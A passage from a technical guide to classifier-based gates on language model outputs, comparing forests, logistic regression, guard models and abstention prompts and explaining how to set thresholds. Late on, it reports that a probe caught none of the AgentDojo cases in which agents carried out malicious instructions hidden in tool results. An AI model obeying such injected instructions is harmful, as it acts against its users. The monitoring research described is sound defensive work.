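Kamath and colleagues mainly compared their forest with the base model's own top probability. Other options range from a threshold on a single number to a second large model that judges every answer. A random forest makes most sense when the operator has several hundred labelled outputs and a modest number of features whose meanings depend on one another. For example, answer length can indicate an error in some kinds of task but not others.

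| Method | Labels needed for | Computation after the features | How to inspect a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on one number | the threshold | one comparison | read the number |
| Logistic regression | training and the threshold | one multiplication per feature | read the weights |
| Random forest or gradient boosting | training and the threshold | hundreds or thousands of comparisons | change one feature and score the answer again |
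| Small neural network | training and the threshold | thousands of multiplications | as for a forest |
| Probe on activations | training and the threshold | one multiplication per activation | difficult, because single activations rarely have a clear meaning |
| Guard model | the threshold | a run of a model with billions of parameters | reword the policy and compare |
| Large model as judge | checking the judge | a run of a large model | read its explanation, which may not be the real reason |
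| Asking the base model to abstain | checking the result | almost none | read the reply |

A forest of 100 trees with a depth of 4 makes at most 400 comparisons per answer, while a language model with 3 billion parameters performs roughly 6 billion operations for every token it reads. The forest therefore adds very little compute, and the gate's total compute depends on how its features are produced. If a second language model produces them, the gate is no faster than a guard model of the same size as that second model.

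### One score or twenty

Liu and colleagues measured how much a forest improves on single scores that need no training, such as the average entropy of the answer's tokens. They used three open models from 2023 and 2024 (LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA3-8B and Gemma-7B) and tested them on two question sets (TriviaQA and CoQA), French-to-English translation, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The forest had 100 trees of depth 4 and used the 20 probability and entropy features described earlier, or five for MMLU.

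The table gives AUROCs for two of the base models. The last two columns are for larger forests that also use a language model's activations.

| Base model | Task | Best single score | Forest on probabilities | With the base model's activations | With a second model's activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | TriviaQA | 0.773 | 0.811 | 0.897 | 0.925 |
| | CoQA | 0.603 | 0.667 | 0.807 | 0.848 |
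| | Translation | 0.712 | 0.724 | 0.779 | 0.792 |
| | MMLU | 0.698 | 0.698 | 0.719 | 0.732 |
| LLaMA3-8B | TriviaQA | 0.853 | 0.861 | 0.874 | 0.843 |
| | CoQA | 0.716 | 0.737 | 0.769 | 0.745 |
| | Translation | 0.729 | 0.724 | 0.745 | 0.700 |
| | MMLU | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.830 | 0.766 |

Across 12 combinations of model and task, the random forest using probabilities beat the best single score by a median of only 0.012. For LLaMA3-8B on TriviaQA, the gain was 0.008.

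The comparison slightly favors the best single score, because that score was chosen by its results on the test data. Without a forest, an operator has to choose a score beforehand and may choose a poor one. For LLaMA2-7B on TriviaQA, average entropy had an AUROC of 0.773, while the probability of the least likely token had 0.565. For Gemma-7B, average entropy was the best of the four probability scores on translation but tied for the worst on CoQA.

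Labelled data can also be used to test whether a simpler method is enough. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) fits a logistic regression on five features but uses a single feature instead whenever that feature does better on the validation data, so some of its final detectors are single features. Comparing a forest with single features in the same way takes minutes and sometimes shows that the forest is unnecessary. Untrained scores also beat trained classifiers on most datasets in the GPT-5.4 comparison described earlier.

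The labels may also give the trained methods an advantage. Liu and colleagues counted an answer to a TriviaQA or CoQA question as correct if its ROUGE-1 score, which measures shared words, was at least 0.3. This rule shares ROUGE-L's bias against long answers, and a forest can learn that bias. MMLU avoids the problem because its answers are single letters. On MMLU, the probability features gained between 0 and 0.034 over the best single score, and adding activations raised the gain to between 0.021 and 0.091.

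### Activations and a second model

For the larger forests, Liu and colleagues took activations from the middle layer of the language model, at the last token of the question and the last token of the answer. With the 20 probability features, this gave 8,212 features for the LLaMA models, too many for a modest training set. They kept the 20 and selected 300 activations: the 100 with the largest weights in a Lasso regression (a linear model that pushes most weights to zero), the 100 with the highest mutual information with the label, and the 100 most strongly correlated with it. The forest had 150 trees of depth 8, with 45 candidate features at each split.

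These results show that activations contain useful information, but not that a random forest is needed to extract it. The obvious alternative is a linear probe, such as the one Anthropic tested as a first stage. *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (2025) uses a linear probe to predict whether the model's next token will be correct. Liu and colleagues used forests throughout, so their paper doesn't show which method is better.

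If the base model is closed, a second, open model can supply the activations:

1. The base model answers a set of labelled questions.
2. The second model reads each question and answer as one text, and the operator records its activations and token probabilities.
3. The forest learns to predict the labels from these features.
4. In use, the second model reads every new answer before the forest scores it.

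Gemma-7B supplied the features for the two LLaMA models, and LLaMA2-7B supplied them for Gemma-7B. For LLaMA2-7B on TriviaQA, Gemma's features worked better than the base model's own (0.925 against 0.897), possibly because Gemma could answer more of the questions. Even using the smaller Gemma-2B worked better than using LLaMA2-7B's own probabilities. For LLaMA3-8B, however, the random forest on Gemma-7B's features did worse than the best single score on three of the four tasks. The method is likely to work less well when the base model is much stronger than any open model.

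### Performance on unfamiliar inputs

Liu and colleagues also trained each forest on one question set and tested it on the other. The two sets are quite different, since CoQA questions are about a given passage, while TriviaQA questions test the model's recall. The table summarises six tests for each kind of forest (three base models, two directions). A loss is the drop in AUROC compared with training and testing on the same dataset.

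| Features | Average loss | Smallest and largest loss | Still better than the best single score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.017 | 0.002 and 0.044 | 3 of 6 |
| Base model's activations added | 0.028 | 0.011 and 0.044 | 5 of 6 |
| Second model's activations | 0.028 | 0.008 and 0.037 | 2 of 6 |

The losses are small, but the forest on probabilities had only a small advantage to begin with, and that advantage disappeared in half of the tests. Activations lost more but still came out ahead because they started higher. The last row is a harsh test because an operator who needs a second model often can't get the base model's probabilities. That operator could instead use semantic entropy or ask the model how confident it is, and the forest beat both in four of the six tests.

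A milder change had little effect. Liu and colleagues split the 57 MMLU subjects into groups of 40 and 17, trained on one group and tested on the other. The AUROC of the forest that used probabilities changed by at most 0.006.

Xie, Lesperance and Taylor (2026), in *Hierarchy-Aware Supervised Uncertainty Estimation for Black-Box LLM Taxonomic Reasoning*, applied the second-model method to a newer base model and a harder task. GPT-4o classified insects, spiders and other arthropods from descriptions of photographs, working from class through order, family and genus to species and stopping at the first rank where it was unsure. Three open models supplied the features, and a neural network with two layers of 16 units replaced the forest. Xie and colleagues treated each rank of each photograph as a separate example. Across all ranks, the average token log-probability had an AUROC of 0.573, while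 the best networks reached 0.75 to 0.80.

Most of this gain could come from knowing the rank. GPT-4o was right about the class 97% of the time but about the genus only 45% of the time. Given the number of attempts and the accuracy at each rank, a score based on rank alone would have an AUROC of about 0.78. Within ranks, the networks did badly. With features from Qwen3 30B, one of the three open models, their average AUROC across the five ranks was between 0.49 and 0.52, about the same as guessing, while the log-probability averaged 0.62. Xie and colleagues blame the small number of examples at the finer ranks, where GPT-4o often declined to answer.

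A high AUROC on a mixture of taxonomic ranks can still be useful, because a single threshold for all ranks does release fewer errors. But it would not help an operator decide which species identifications to trust. Evaluations of a gate that covers several tasks or document types should report AUROC separately for each.

### CHECK: a forest combined with two other classifiers

Garcia-Fernandez, Felipe and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy AI for Medicine*, describe CHECK, a system that looks for false statements in medical answers. It compares answers with a database and also uses a classifier that doesn't need one. The classifier's features come from running five open models on each answer. They describe the models' token probabilities and how much these differ between models, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models give every possible next token the same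 probability. The system records each quantity's average over the answer's tokens and the spread and shape of its distribution.

A random forest of 1,000 trees, a logistic regression and XGBoost each score the answer. A second logistic regression combines the three scores, an arrangement called stacking. The system trains this second regression on scores for examples that were not in the three classifiers' training data, so that it does not give too much weight to whichever classifier memorised that data best.

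On answers about clinical trials, the AUROC was 0.95. On a new set of answers about diseases, half of which GPT-4o had rewritten to be false, it was 0.96. The decisions changed much more than the ranking did:

| Test set | Hallucinations caught | True answers flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trials | 66% | 4% | 0.95 |
| Diseases | 97% | 21% | 0.96 |

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so the old threshold may fail on unfamiliar inputs even if the AUROC is stable. Shorter text was also harder to classify. For single claims rather than whole paragraphs, the AUROC was 0.90 on the clinical trials and 0.76 on the diseases.

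The results on clinical trials may be too optimistic. The true answers came mostly from a base model given a full summary of the trial, and the false ones mostly from the same model given only the trial's title. The classifier could therefore do well partly by recognising answers generated from a title alone. The random split could also put answers about the same trial in both the training and the test set. The paper's most striking figure, a fall in the hallucination rate from 31% to 0.3%, compares these two ways of prompting the base model and doesn't measure the classifier.

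The classifier's score can also help identify which questions merit extra computation. On a medical exam of 1,273 questions, Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues had GPT-4o answer the 40% that the classifier rated most suspicious 12 times each, then took a majority vote. Accuracy rose from 90.9% to 92.1%, or about 15 more correct answers.

CHECK also tested the three classifiers separately but doesn't report those results, so it doesn't show whether the forest contributed anything that the simpler logistic regression did not.

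### Forests, boosting and logistic regression on the same features

Logistic regression is the natural first rival. It passes a weighted sum of the features through the same S-shaped curve as Platt scaling:

g(v) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …))).

Suppose v₁ is the largest negative log-probability in the answer and v₂ is the number of tokens. Their weights are 1.5 and 0.01, and b is −3. An answer with v₁ = 1.2 and 40 tokens scores 0.31, and one with the same v₁ and 240 tokens scores 0.77. We can read the reason directly from the weights, since the 200 extra tokens add 2 to the weighted sum.

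In the logistic regression formula, each extra token adds the same amount to the sum, whatever the other features are. If long answers are suspicious in data extraction but normal in summaries, the operator has to add a feature for that combination, while a forest can find it by splitting on the task first. If no training answer had more than 240 tokens, logistic regression would still give an 800-token answer with the same v₁ a score of 0.999. A forest would have no cut-offs above 240, so it would score that answer as if it had 240 tokens. Neither behaviour is reliable, so it is safer to send answers outside the training range to another check.

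Few studies directly compare classifiers on language model outputs, and the clearest comparison favours logistic regression over boosting. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) predicted whether a model's written reasoning would lead to a right answer. They used 30 features describing how the model's uncertainty changed along the way, such as its average near the start and its overall slope. Across five small open models and two sets of maths and logic problems, logistic regression had a higher average AUROC than boosting in nine of ten cases, by 0.035 on average, though most single differences were small compared with the variation between test folds. Many of the features come from straight-line fits and averages, which may suit a linear classifier.

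The best direct evidence for forests comes from tool calls, where a model has to write a correct request to another program. *MICE for CATs* (2025) trained a logistic regression and a forest of 1,000 trees on the same features. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026) describes these features as the probability of the whole call and measures of text similarity based on the model's internals, and reports that the data covered 50 programs. *LLM Microscope* (2025) uses forests of 300 trees because, in earlier work it cites on tool-using agents, forests gave better-calibrated confidence than logistic regression and other simple classifiers.

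Small neural networks rarely do much better than simpler classifiers when there are few features. Zhang and colleagues compared three classifiers that used only log-probabilities on TriviaQA. A single threshold was right 73.1% of the time, a depth-3 tree 74.4% and a neural network 74.5%, each with a standard deviation of more than one point. *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight* (2025) predicted errors from probability features and found that switching from logistic regression to a small network rarely changed the outcome. With richer features, the network was steadier on difficult tasks such as recognising metaphors, while logistic regression sometimes did better on the smallest base models.

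Recent detectors often use logistic regression rather than a random forest. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) applies it to features from a second model, including up to 224 summaries of token probabilities, and Pawar and colleagues use it in both of their trained methods. The forest described earlier, which chose among alternative answers, beat a linear ranker, but its benefit was not established.

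Forests can be a good choice when labels are scarce, though the evidence comes from a different field. *FORESTLLM* (2026) tested classifiers with very small training sets drawn from "adult", a standard dataset of census records. In the table, a score of 0.5 is chance level. TabPFN is a neural network pretrained on many artificial tables.

| Labelled examples | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest | TabPFN |
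|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.539 | 0.500 | 0.629 | 0.691 |
| 16 | 0.667 | 0.685 | 0.725 | 0.746 |
| 48 | 0.726 | 0.757 | 0.795 | 0.832 |

The forest beat both logistic regression and boosting at every training set size, but the results varied widely between runs. The forest's standard deviation was 0.13 with four examples and 0.05 with 48. These results come from a single dataset of census records, not from language model outputs.

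Because the evidence is mixed, an operator should train a logistic regression and a forest on the same data and keep the regression unless the forest is clearly better. With 30 bad and 270 good outputs in the tuning set, an AUROC of 0.8 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.1, so a difference of 0.01 between two classifiers means very little. Resampling the outputs many times and calculating the difference in AUROC each time is a fairer comparison than looking at two separate margins of error. Boosting is worth trying when there are thousands of labels and few of them are wrong, since Breiman's experiment suggests that mislabelled examples harm some forms of boosting more than they harm forests.

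### Guard models and large judges

None of the classifiers described so far processes the meaning of the answer. A random forest that uses only length and token probabilities can't distinguish advice on locking a door from advice on breaking in if both are equally fluent, so enforcing content rules requires a classifier that takes the text as input.

A guard model is a language model trained to detect harmful content. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* describes one released in August 2026, which has 3 billion parameters and runs on one graphics card with 16 GB of memory. The operator writes the rule as a yes-or-no question, such as whether the text promotes violence, and supplies the text or image. The guard computes a score from 0 to 1 by comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as its next token. The operator can therefore add a rule by writing a new question, without retraining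 the guard. According to Mistral AI, the guard matches or beats open guard models up to seven times its size.

An operator can apply a threshold to the guard's score, as with a random forest's. Mistral AI calls the score calibrated, but a guard calibrated on public safety data may not be calibrated on one company's traffic, so the operator still needs labelled outputs to set the threshold. A guard trained on safety rules is also probably a poor choice for finding a wrong invoice amount.

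General models can do the same job from a short instruction. In tests in early 2025, leading general models asked only to classify a prompt as harmful or benign detected more misuse than specialised products did. Some of those products recognised familiar tricks for getting past a model's safeguards but caught none of the plainly worded harmful questions in certain dangerous categories. A vote among three general models raised the best detection rate from 90% to 94% on a sample of 100 prompts. All these products and models are now old, and detection rates don't measure how many harmless prompts a system would block.

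A small classifier can also improve the accuracy of a large model used as a judge. Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite medical answers to make them false, then asked it whether each answer contained a hallucination, using five wordings of each question. The most common verdict was right 96.2% of the time. A classifier trained on the token probabilities behind those verdicts was right 97.7% of the time, and one that used the probabilities of three Llama models reached 98.4%. GPT-4o may be unusually good at detecting falsehoods it wrote itself, but the method can be applied to a random forest by adding the judge's probability of "yes" as a feature.

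### Asking the base model to abstain

The easiest option is to instruct the base model to answer "I don't know" when it lacks the answer. A related method is to prompt it for a numerical confidence score. In Liu and colleagues' tests, these scores gave AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.60, but the models tested were old. Newer experiments show more precisely when an instruction helps.

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, gave three small open models questions with five passages of text. In one condition, the answer was missing from the passages. In another, one passage contained a false answer, made by replacing the right name or number. The models should have abstained in both cases. When told to abstain if the passages contained too little information, they answered at most 1% of the questions with missing evidence but 41.6% of those with misleading evidence.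 In 63% of these wrong decisions, the model repeated the planted answer.

| Method | Answered despite a misleading passage | Answered with good passages |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of abstaining | 58.2% | 91.7% |
| Instruction to abstain | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| Instruction to reason first, then decide | 37.8% | 78.5% |
| Abstain if the model's answer without passages differs | 13.3% | 33.4% |
| Abstain if a passage contradicts that answer | 14.0% | 54.7% |

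The last two methods stopped most of the misleading cases but also rejected many correct answers. A forest that relies on source overlap would have the same weakness as the instruction, because an answer copied from a false passage overlaps with it perfectly.

An instruction also gives the operator little control over how cautious the model is. Kalai and colleagues proposed stating a scoring rule in the prompt, under which a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t. The model should answer only if its chance of being right is above t. (A gate's threshold, by contrast, applies to the chance that the answer is bad.) Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested the rule on 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With t at 0.75, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to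 91%. But with that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points. Abstention rates also barely changed with t in eight other open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. Moon notes that four frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' tests did abstain more as t rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9 they still scored worse than a model that never answers.

Moon then had a program, rather than the model, decide whether to release each answer. The model answered every question and, in a new conversation, judged whether its answer was right. Isotonic regression turned the probability from that judgement into a calibrated chance that the answer was right, and the program released the answer if this chance was above t.

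| Required confidence | Prompt: answered | Prompt: right | External threshold: answered | External threshold: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 0.75 | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

The external threshold is designed to change with t. By the stated scoring rule, it was clearly better at t = 0.5, but the difference was uncertain at 0.75 and tiny at 0.9. These results used calibration labels for the same kind of question as the test. When Moon calibrated on TriviaQA and tested on PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, the system released too many answers at 0.75 and did worse than never answering. For one model at 0.75, calibrating with 100 labelled questions also did worse than never answering, 200 did slightly better, and 2,540 improved the score only a little more.

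Training the model to follow the rule gave fragile results. Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, to abstain according to t, and at t = 0.75 it answered 1% of questions. When the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words" was added to the prompt, it answered at least 93%. An instruction to abstain is still worth including when prompts often lack the necessary information, but a separate gate should control the level of risk.

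### Choosing a classifier

| Situation | Start with | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than about 200 labelled outputs | a threshold on one number | there is little to train on, and single scores are strong |
| Several hundred labels, one uniform task | logistic regression | it often does as well as trees and is easy to read |
| Several hundred labels, mixed tasks or interacting features | a random forest | it can learn when a feature matters |
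| Thousands of reliable labels | a forest and gradient boosting, compared on the same data | neither wins everywhere |
| Access to the base model's activations | a linear probe, then a forest on selected activations | activations add more than the choice of classifier |
| Closed base model without log-probabilities | a forest on a second model's features | it works if the second model knows the subject |
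| Harmful or forbidden content | a guard model | the gate has to read the text |
| Errors that only a careful reader would notice | a large model as judge, with a forest in front | the forest limits how often the judge runs |
| Prompts that often lack the necessary information | an instruction to abstain, plus a gate | the instruction handles missing evidence but not false evidence |

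## Setting the threshold and trading precision against recall

Raising the threshold makes a gate flag fewer outputs, so recall falls or stays the same. Precision usually rises because the outputs still flagged have higher scores. The right balance depends on how much harm each kind of error does, how many outputs people can review and how common bad outputs are.

### The cost rule

Suppose that withholding a good output costs a, releasing a bad one costs b, and correct decisions cost nothing. If a calibrated score gives an output a probability p of being bad, then

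- withholding it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × a;
- releasing it has an expected cost of p × b.

Withholding is cheaper when p × b is greater than (1 − p) × a, which rearranges to

p > a / (a + b).

If both errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 0.5. If releasing a bad output is five times as harmful as withholding a good one, the threshold is 1/6, or 0.17, and the gate will withhold many outputs that are probably good. If withholding a good output is five times as harmful, the threshold is 5/6, or 0.83. Only the ratio of the two harms matters, so the operator can measure them in money, minutes or any other shared unit.

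Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives a general version for cases where correct decisions also have a cost:

t = (F₀ − R₀) / (F₀ − R₀ + R₁ − F₁),

where F₀ and F₁ are the costs of flagging a good and a bad output, and R₀ and R₁ are the costs of releasing them. Suppose a flag sends the output to a reviewer who makes no mistakes. If every review costs €2 and every released bad output costs €40, the threshold is 2 / (2 + 40 − 2), or 0.05.

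Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. Suppose that, compared with no answer, a right answer saves a user 5 minutes and a wrong one wastes 20. Then a is 5, b is 20 and the threshold is 0.2. An operator who compares the wrong answer with a right one will put its cost at 25 minutes and get a threshold of 0.17. This is too low because the simple rule assumes that correctly withholding an answer costs nothing, but compared with a right answer it costs 5 minutes. It is safer to measure every outcome against the user's position before the gate decides.

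The costs can differ from one output to the next. Elkan's example is credit card payments, where approving a fraudulent one costs the amount of the payment. If typing in an invoice by hand costs €3 and a wrong amount costs a tenth of the invoice, the threshold is 0.375 for a €50 invoice and 0.006 for a €5,000 one. Few gates can estimate a risk as low as 0.006, so in practice a person should check all the large invoices.

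The scoring rule for prompts that Moon tested follows the same reasoning. In the version in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a right answer still earns 1 point, but abstaining earns nothing and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, which is 3 at t = 0.75. With that penalty, it is better to abstain when the chance of being wrong is above 0.25, which is also when the cost rule with a = 1 and b = 3 withholds an answer.

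All of this assumes that the score is a true probability. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that if the ratio of error costs is fixed, the score has to be accurate only at the threshold, and elsewhere it only has to rank the outputs correctly. An operator who expects to change the threshold as costs change needs a score that is calibrated over its whole range. With an uncalibrated score, the operator can try each possible threshold on the calibration set, add up the costs of the errors, and choose the threshold with the lowest total.

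Kramár and colleagues used a version of this method for their cyberattack probe. They minimised a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 on false alarms about ordinary prompts, 2 on false alarms about harmless security questions and 5 on missed attacks. An earlier version gave missed attacks a weight of 1. For the probe they selected, the change from 1 to 5 cut the share of short attacks missed from 16.7% to 8.6%, but raised the false positive rate on ordinary short prompts from 0.2% to 0.7%. (The weights also determined which of 100 training runs they kept, so the threshold may not explain the whole change.)

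Weighting error rates is different from weighting individual errors. If only 1% of prompts were attacks, weighting the false alarm rate ten times as heavily as the miss rate would still make one missed attack count about ten times as much as one false alarm.

### A filter for clinicians' queries

Unell and colleagues published the full counts for five thresholds, so we can use them to test the cost rule. Their filter is a logistic regression with balanced class weights, and it runs before the base model generates any output. They tried all 31 combinations of five kinds of feature: an embedding of the query, the user's job, the department, the length of the patient's record, and which of two base models would answer (GPT-4.1 mini or GPT-4o mini). The combination that performed best on the tuning data used every feature except record length.

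| Features or method | AUROC on the test data |
|---|---|
| Query, job, department and base model | 0.719 |
| Job, department and base model | 0.715 |
| Department alone | 0.661 |
| Query alone | 0.618 |
| GPT-4.1 as a judge | 0.52 to 0.53 |

The 95% confidence interval for the best combination is 0.670 to 0.767. GPT-4.1 did barely better than chance, whether or not it was given the job, department and base model. It had to predict the user's reaction from the query, without seeing an answer or any past ratings, so the comparison doesn't test a judge that reads the answer. The comparison does show how much a small model can gain from local labels.

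The text of the query added almost nothing to the other three features. The filter mostly learned which users reject answers and which base model's answers they reject more often. In cardiology, physicians rejected 9 of 10 rated answers and nurse practitioners rejected 1 of 40. Overall, users rejected 47% of the answers from GPT-4o mini and 26% of those from GPT-4.1 mini. If the two models received similar queries, sending every query to GPT-4.1 mini might have helped more than filtering.

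These results come from the 878 rated queries. People who rate an answer may feel more strongly about it than those who don't, so the results may not hold for the unrated 98%. The thresholds also stayed at their pre-test values through the weekly retraining. Retraining can change a query's score, so it is safer to recheck the threshold each time.

Users rejected 168 of the 427 test answers, or 39%, and accepted 259. Here a released query is one the base model would be allowed to answer.

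| Threshold | Rejected answers flagged | Accepted answers flagged | Accepted answers released | Rejected answers released | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.833 | 22 | 3 | 256 | 146 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| 0.565 | 80 | 55 | 204 | 88 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| 0.365 | 138 | 125 | 134 | 30 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| 0.206 | 158 | 188 | 71 | 10 | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| 0.102 | 167 | 248 | 11 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

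Unell and colleagues suggest a high threshold for withholding answers. At 0.833, just three flags are wrong, but the rejection rate among released answers falls only from 39% to 36%. They suggest low thresholds for milder actions, such as a warning or a further check. The lowest threshold flags 415 of the 427 queries, so using it is almost the same as checking every answer.

### Three cost cases

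The next table shows the weighted total of the errors at each threshold. The less serious kind of error counts as 1 and the other as 1 or 5.

| Threshold | Equal costs | Releasing a bad answer costs 5 | Withholding a good answer costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 168 | 840 | 168 |
| 0.833 | 149 | 733 | 161 |
| 0.565 | 143 | 495 | 363 |
| 0.365 | 155 | 275 | 655 |
| 0.206 | 198 | 238 | 950 |
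| 0.102 | 249 | 253 | 1,241 |
| Flag everything | 259 | 259 | 1,295 |

The cheapest thresholds are 0.565, 0.206 and 0.833. The cost rule gives 0.5, 0.17 and 0.83, and in each case the cheapest threshold is the closest of the five. This is better than one might expect, since balanced class weights usually make the scores too high. Subtracting neighbouring rows of the counts shows how often users rejected answers in each range of scores:

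| Score | Queries | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.833 or more | 25 | 88% |
| 0.565 to 0.833 | 110 | 53% |
| 0.365 to 0.565 | 128 | 45% |
| 0.206 to 0.365 | 83 | 24% |
| 0.102 to 0.206 | 69 | 13% |
| Below 0.102 | 12 | 8% |

A group of outputs is worth flagging if its share of bad ones is above a/(a + b), where a is the harm of withholding a good answer and b is the harm of releasing a bad one. If the two are equally harmful, the group at 53% is worth flagging and the group at 45% is not, so the best threshold is 0.565. If releasing a bad answer is five times as harmful, the limit is 17%, and flagging should extend down to the group at 24% but not the one at 13%. If withholding a good answer is five times as harmful, the limit is 83%, and only the top group is above it. This check uses observed frequencies, so it works even if the scores are not true probabilities.

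The scores seem too high between 0.565 and 0.833, where users rejected only 53% of the answers, but lower scores match the observed rejection rates fairly well. One likely reason for the match is that rejections rose from about 28% of the earlier ratings to 39% in the test period, which would have offset part of the inflation in the scores.

The savings are modest. With equal costs, the best threshold makes 143 errors, compared with 168 without any gate. When releasing a bad answer costs five times as much, the best threshold costs 238, and flagging everything costs 259. In the third case, the gate saves 7 out of 168. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, treat this comparison as a test of whether a model is useful at all. Their measure, net benefit, is

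(bad outputs flagged − good outputs flagged × t / (1 − t)) / all outputs,

where t is the threshold from the cost rule. Flagging nothing has a net benefit of zero, and a useful gate has to beat both that and flagging everything.

### Move the threshold instead of rebalancing the data

When bad outputs are rare, a threshold of 0.5 may catch hardly any of them. People often respond by training on equal numbers of good and bad examples. In 2001, Elkan recommended instead training on the data as they are, and only then accounting for how harmful each kind of error is.

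Van den Goorbergh and colleagues tested the advice on 3,369 patients with ovarian tumours, 20% of them malignant. A logistic regression trained on the original data caught 31% of the cancers at a threshold of 0.5, with a false positive rate of 4%. Lowering the threshold to 0.192, the share of malignant tumours in the training data, or rebalancing the data in any of three ways raised recall to between 69% and 75% and the false positive rate to between 22% and 26%. The AUROC hardly changed. But the rebalanced models greatly overestimated the risk of cancer, so at any risk threshold for treatment of 0.3 or more, using them was worse than treating nobody.

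Tree ensembles tolerate class weights better. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) tested random forests and boosted trees on five public datasets and measured calibration as the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies. The gap was 0.052 without correction, 0.058 with class weights and 0.186 after discarding enough common examples to balance the classes. In the worst case, a dataset with only 34 rare examples, discarding left about 50 examples to train on and raised the gap from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu's forests had no depth limit, and class weights may distort shallower forests more.

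SMOTE, a popular method that creates artificial examples of the rare class, worsened calibration only slightly in Liu's tests, and Platt scaling more than corrected this. But *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of the method, concludes that tuning the threshold shifts the balance between false positives and false negatives just as well, without changing the probabilities.

### F-beta

Operators who can't put a cost on errors often choose the threshold with the highest F-beta, a combination of precision P and recall R:

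Fβ = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R).

With β = 1 this is the F1 score. A larger β gives more weight to recall and a smaller one to precision. In terms of counts, the formula is

Fβ = (1 + β²) × TP / ((1 + β²) × TP + β² × FN + FP),

where TP is the number of bad outputs flagged, FN the number missed and FP the number of good outputs flagged. At the threshold of 0.365, F1 is 276 / (276 + 30 + 125), or 0.640.

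Unell and colleagues chose each of their five thresholds by maximising F-beta on the tuning data. The table gives the results on the test data. The last column shows approximately how many times worse releasing a bad answer must be than withholding a good one for the cost rule to give the same threshold.

| β | Threshold | Fβ of the gate | Fβ of flagging everything | Implied cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
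| 0.12 | 0.833 | 0.809 | 0.397 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.565 | 0.565 | 0.448 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.365 | 0.640 | 0.565 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 0.206 | 0.776 | 0.764 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 0.102 | 0.915 | 0.917 | 17.6 |

Flagging every query would have scored slightly higher than the 0.915 achieved at β = 4. An F-beta score means little unless it is compared with that baseline.

The implied weights on false positives and false negatives follow from a theorem in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014), which states that with calibrated scores, the threshold that maximises F1 is half the maximum F1. For the clinical filter that would be about 0.32, not far from the 0.365 chosen on the tuning data. For other values of β, the best threshold is the maximum Fβ divided by 1 + β².

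The implied weight of a miss relative to a false alarm therefore depends on how good the gate is. If a gate's best F1 is 0.8, the threshold is 0.4 and a miss counts 1.5 times as much as a false alarm. If the best F1 is 0.2, the threshold is 0.1 and a miss counts nine times as much. Lipton and colleagues show that a classifier with no information maximises expected F1 by flagging everything. An operator who tunes for F1 may get more false alarms after moving to a harder task, even though each kind of error matters as much as it did before.

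*Optimal rates for F-score binary classification* (2019) notes that the best threshold on true probabilities also can't exceed 1/(1 + β²), because Fβ can't exceed 1. At β = 4 the limit is 0.059, but the clinical filter's threshold is 0.102. Inflated scores would explain the higher threshold, but so would chance, since the tuning data had only 162 queries. F-beta is convenient for comparing gates on the same data, but an operator who knows even roughly how much worse one kind of error is than the other should use that to set the threshold.

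### A false positive budget

Another option is to limit the share of good outputs that the gate may flag, then catch as many bad ones as possible within that limit. With 270 good outputs in the calibration set and a limit of 5%, the gate may flag 13 of them, so the threshold goes just above the 14th highest score. This method doesn't require an estimate of how harmful each kind of error is, and the limit still holds if bad outputs become more or less common, as long as the good ones stay similar. It suits gates for rare misuse, where most of the people affected have done nothing wrong.

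A tight limit on false positives can leave little recall. Of the clinical filter's five thresholds, only 0.833 keeps the false positive rate within 5%. Its rate is 1.2%, and it catches 13% of rejections. The next threshold down, 0.565, has a false positive rate of 21%.

A good AUROC doesn't guarantee useful recall within the false alarm budget. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested probes on the activations of AI agents. In AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the results of an agent's tools, a probe had an AUROC of 0.92 for predicting whether the agent would carry out the instructions. At the threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent did. Thresholds set for a 10% rate gave false alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on the test data. On two other benchmarks, recall was 64% and 72% at the 5% setting.

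Gao counted a false alarm if the probe flagged any safe attempt among ten at the same task. An operator likewise has to decide whether the false-alarm budget applies to each check, each answer or each user's task, because false alarms add up over repeated checks.

### A target for the released error rate

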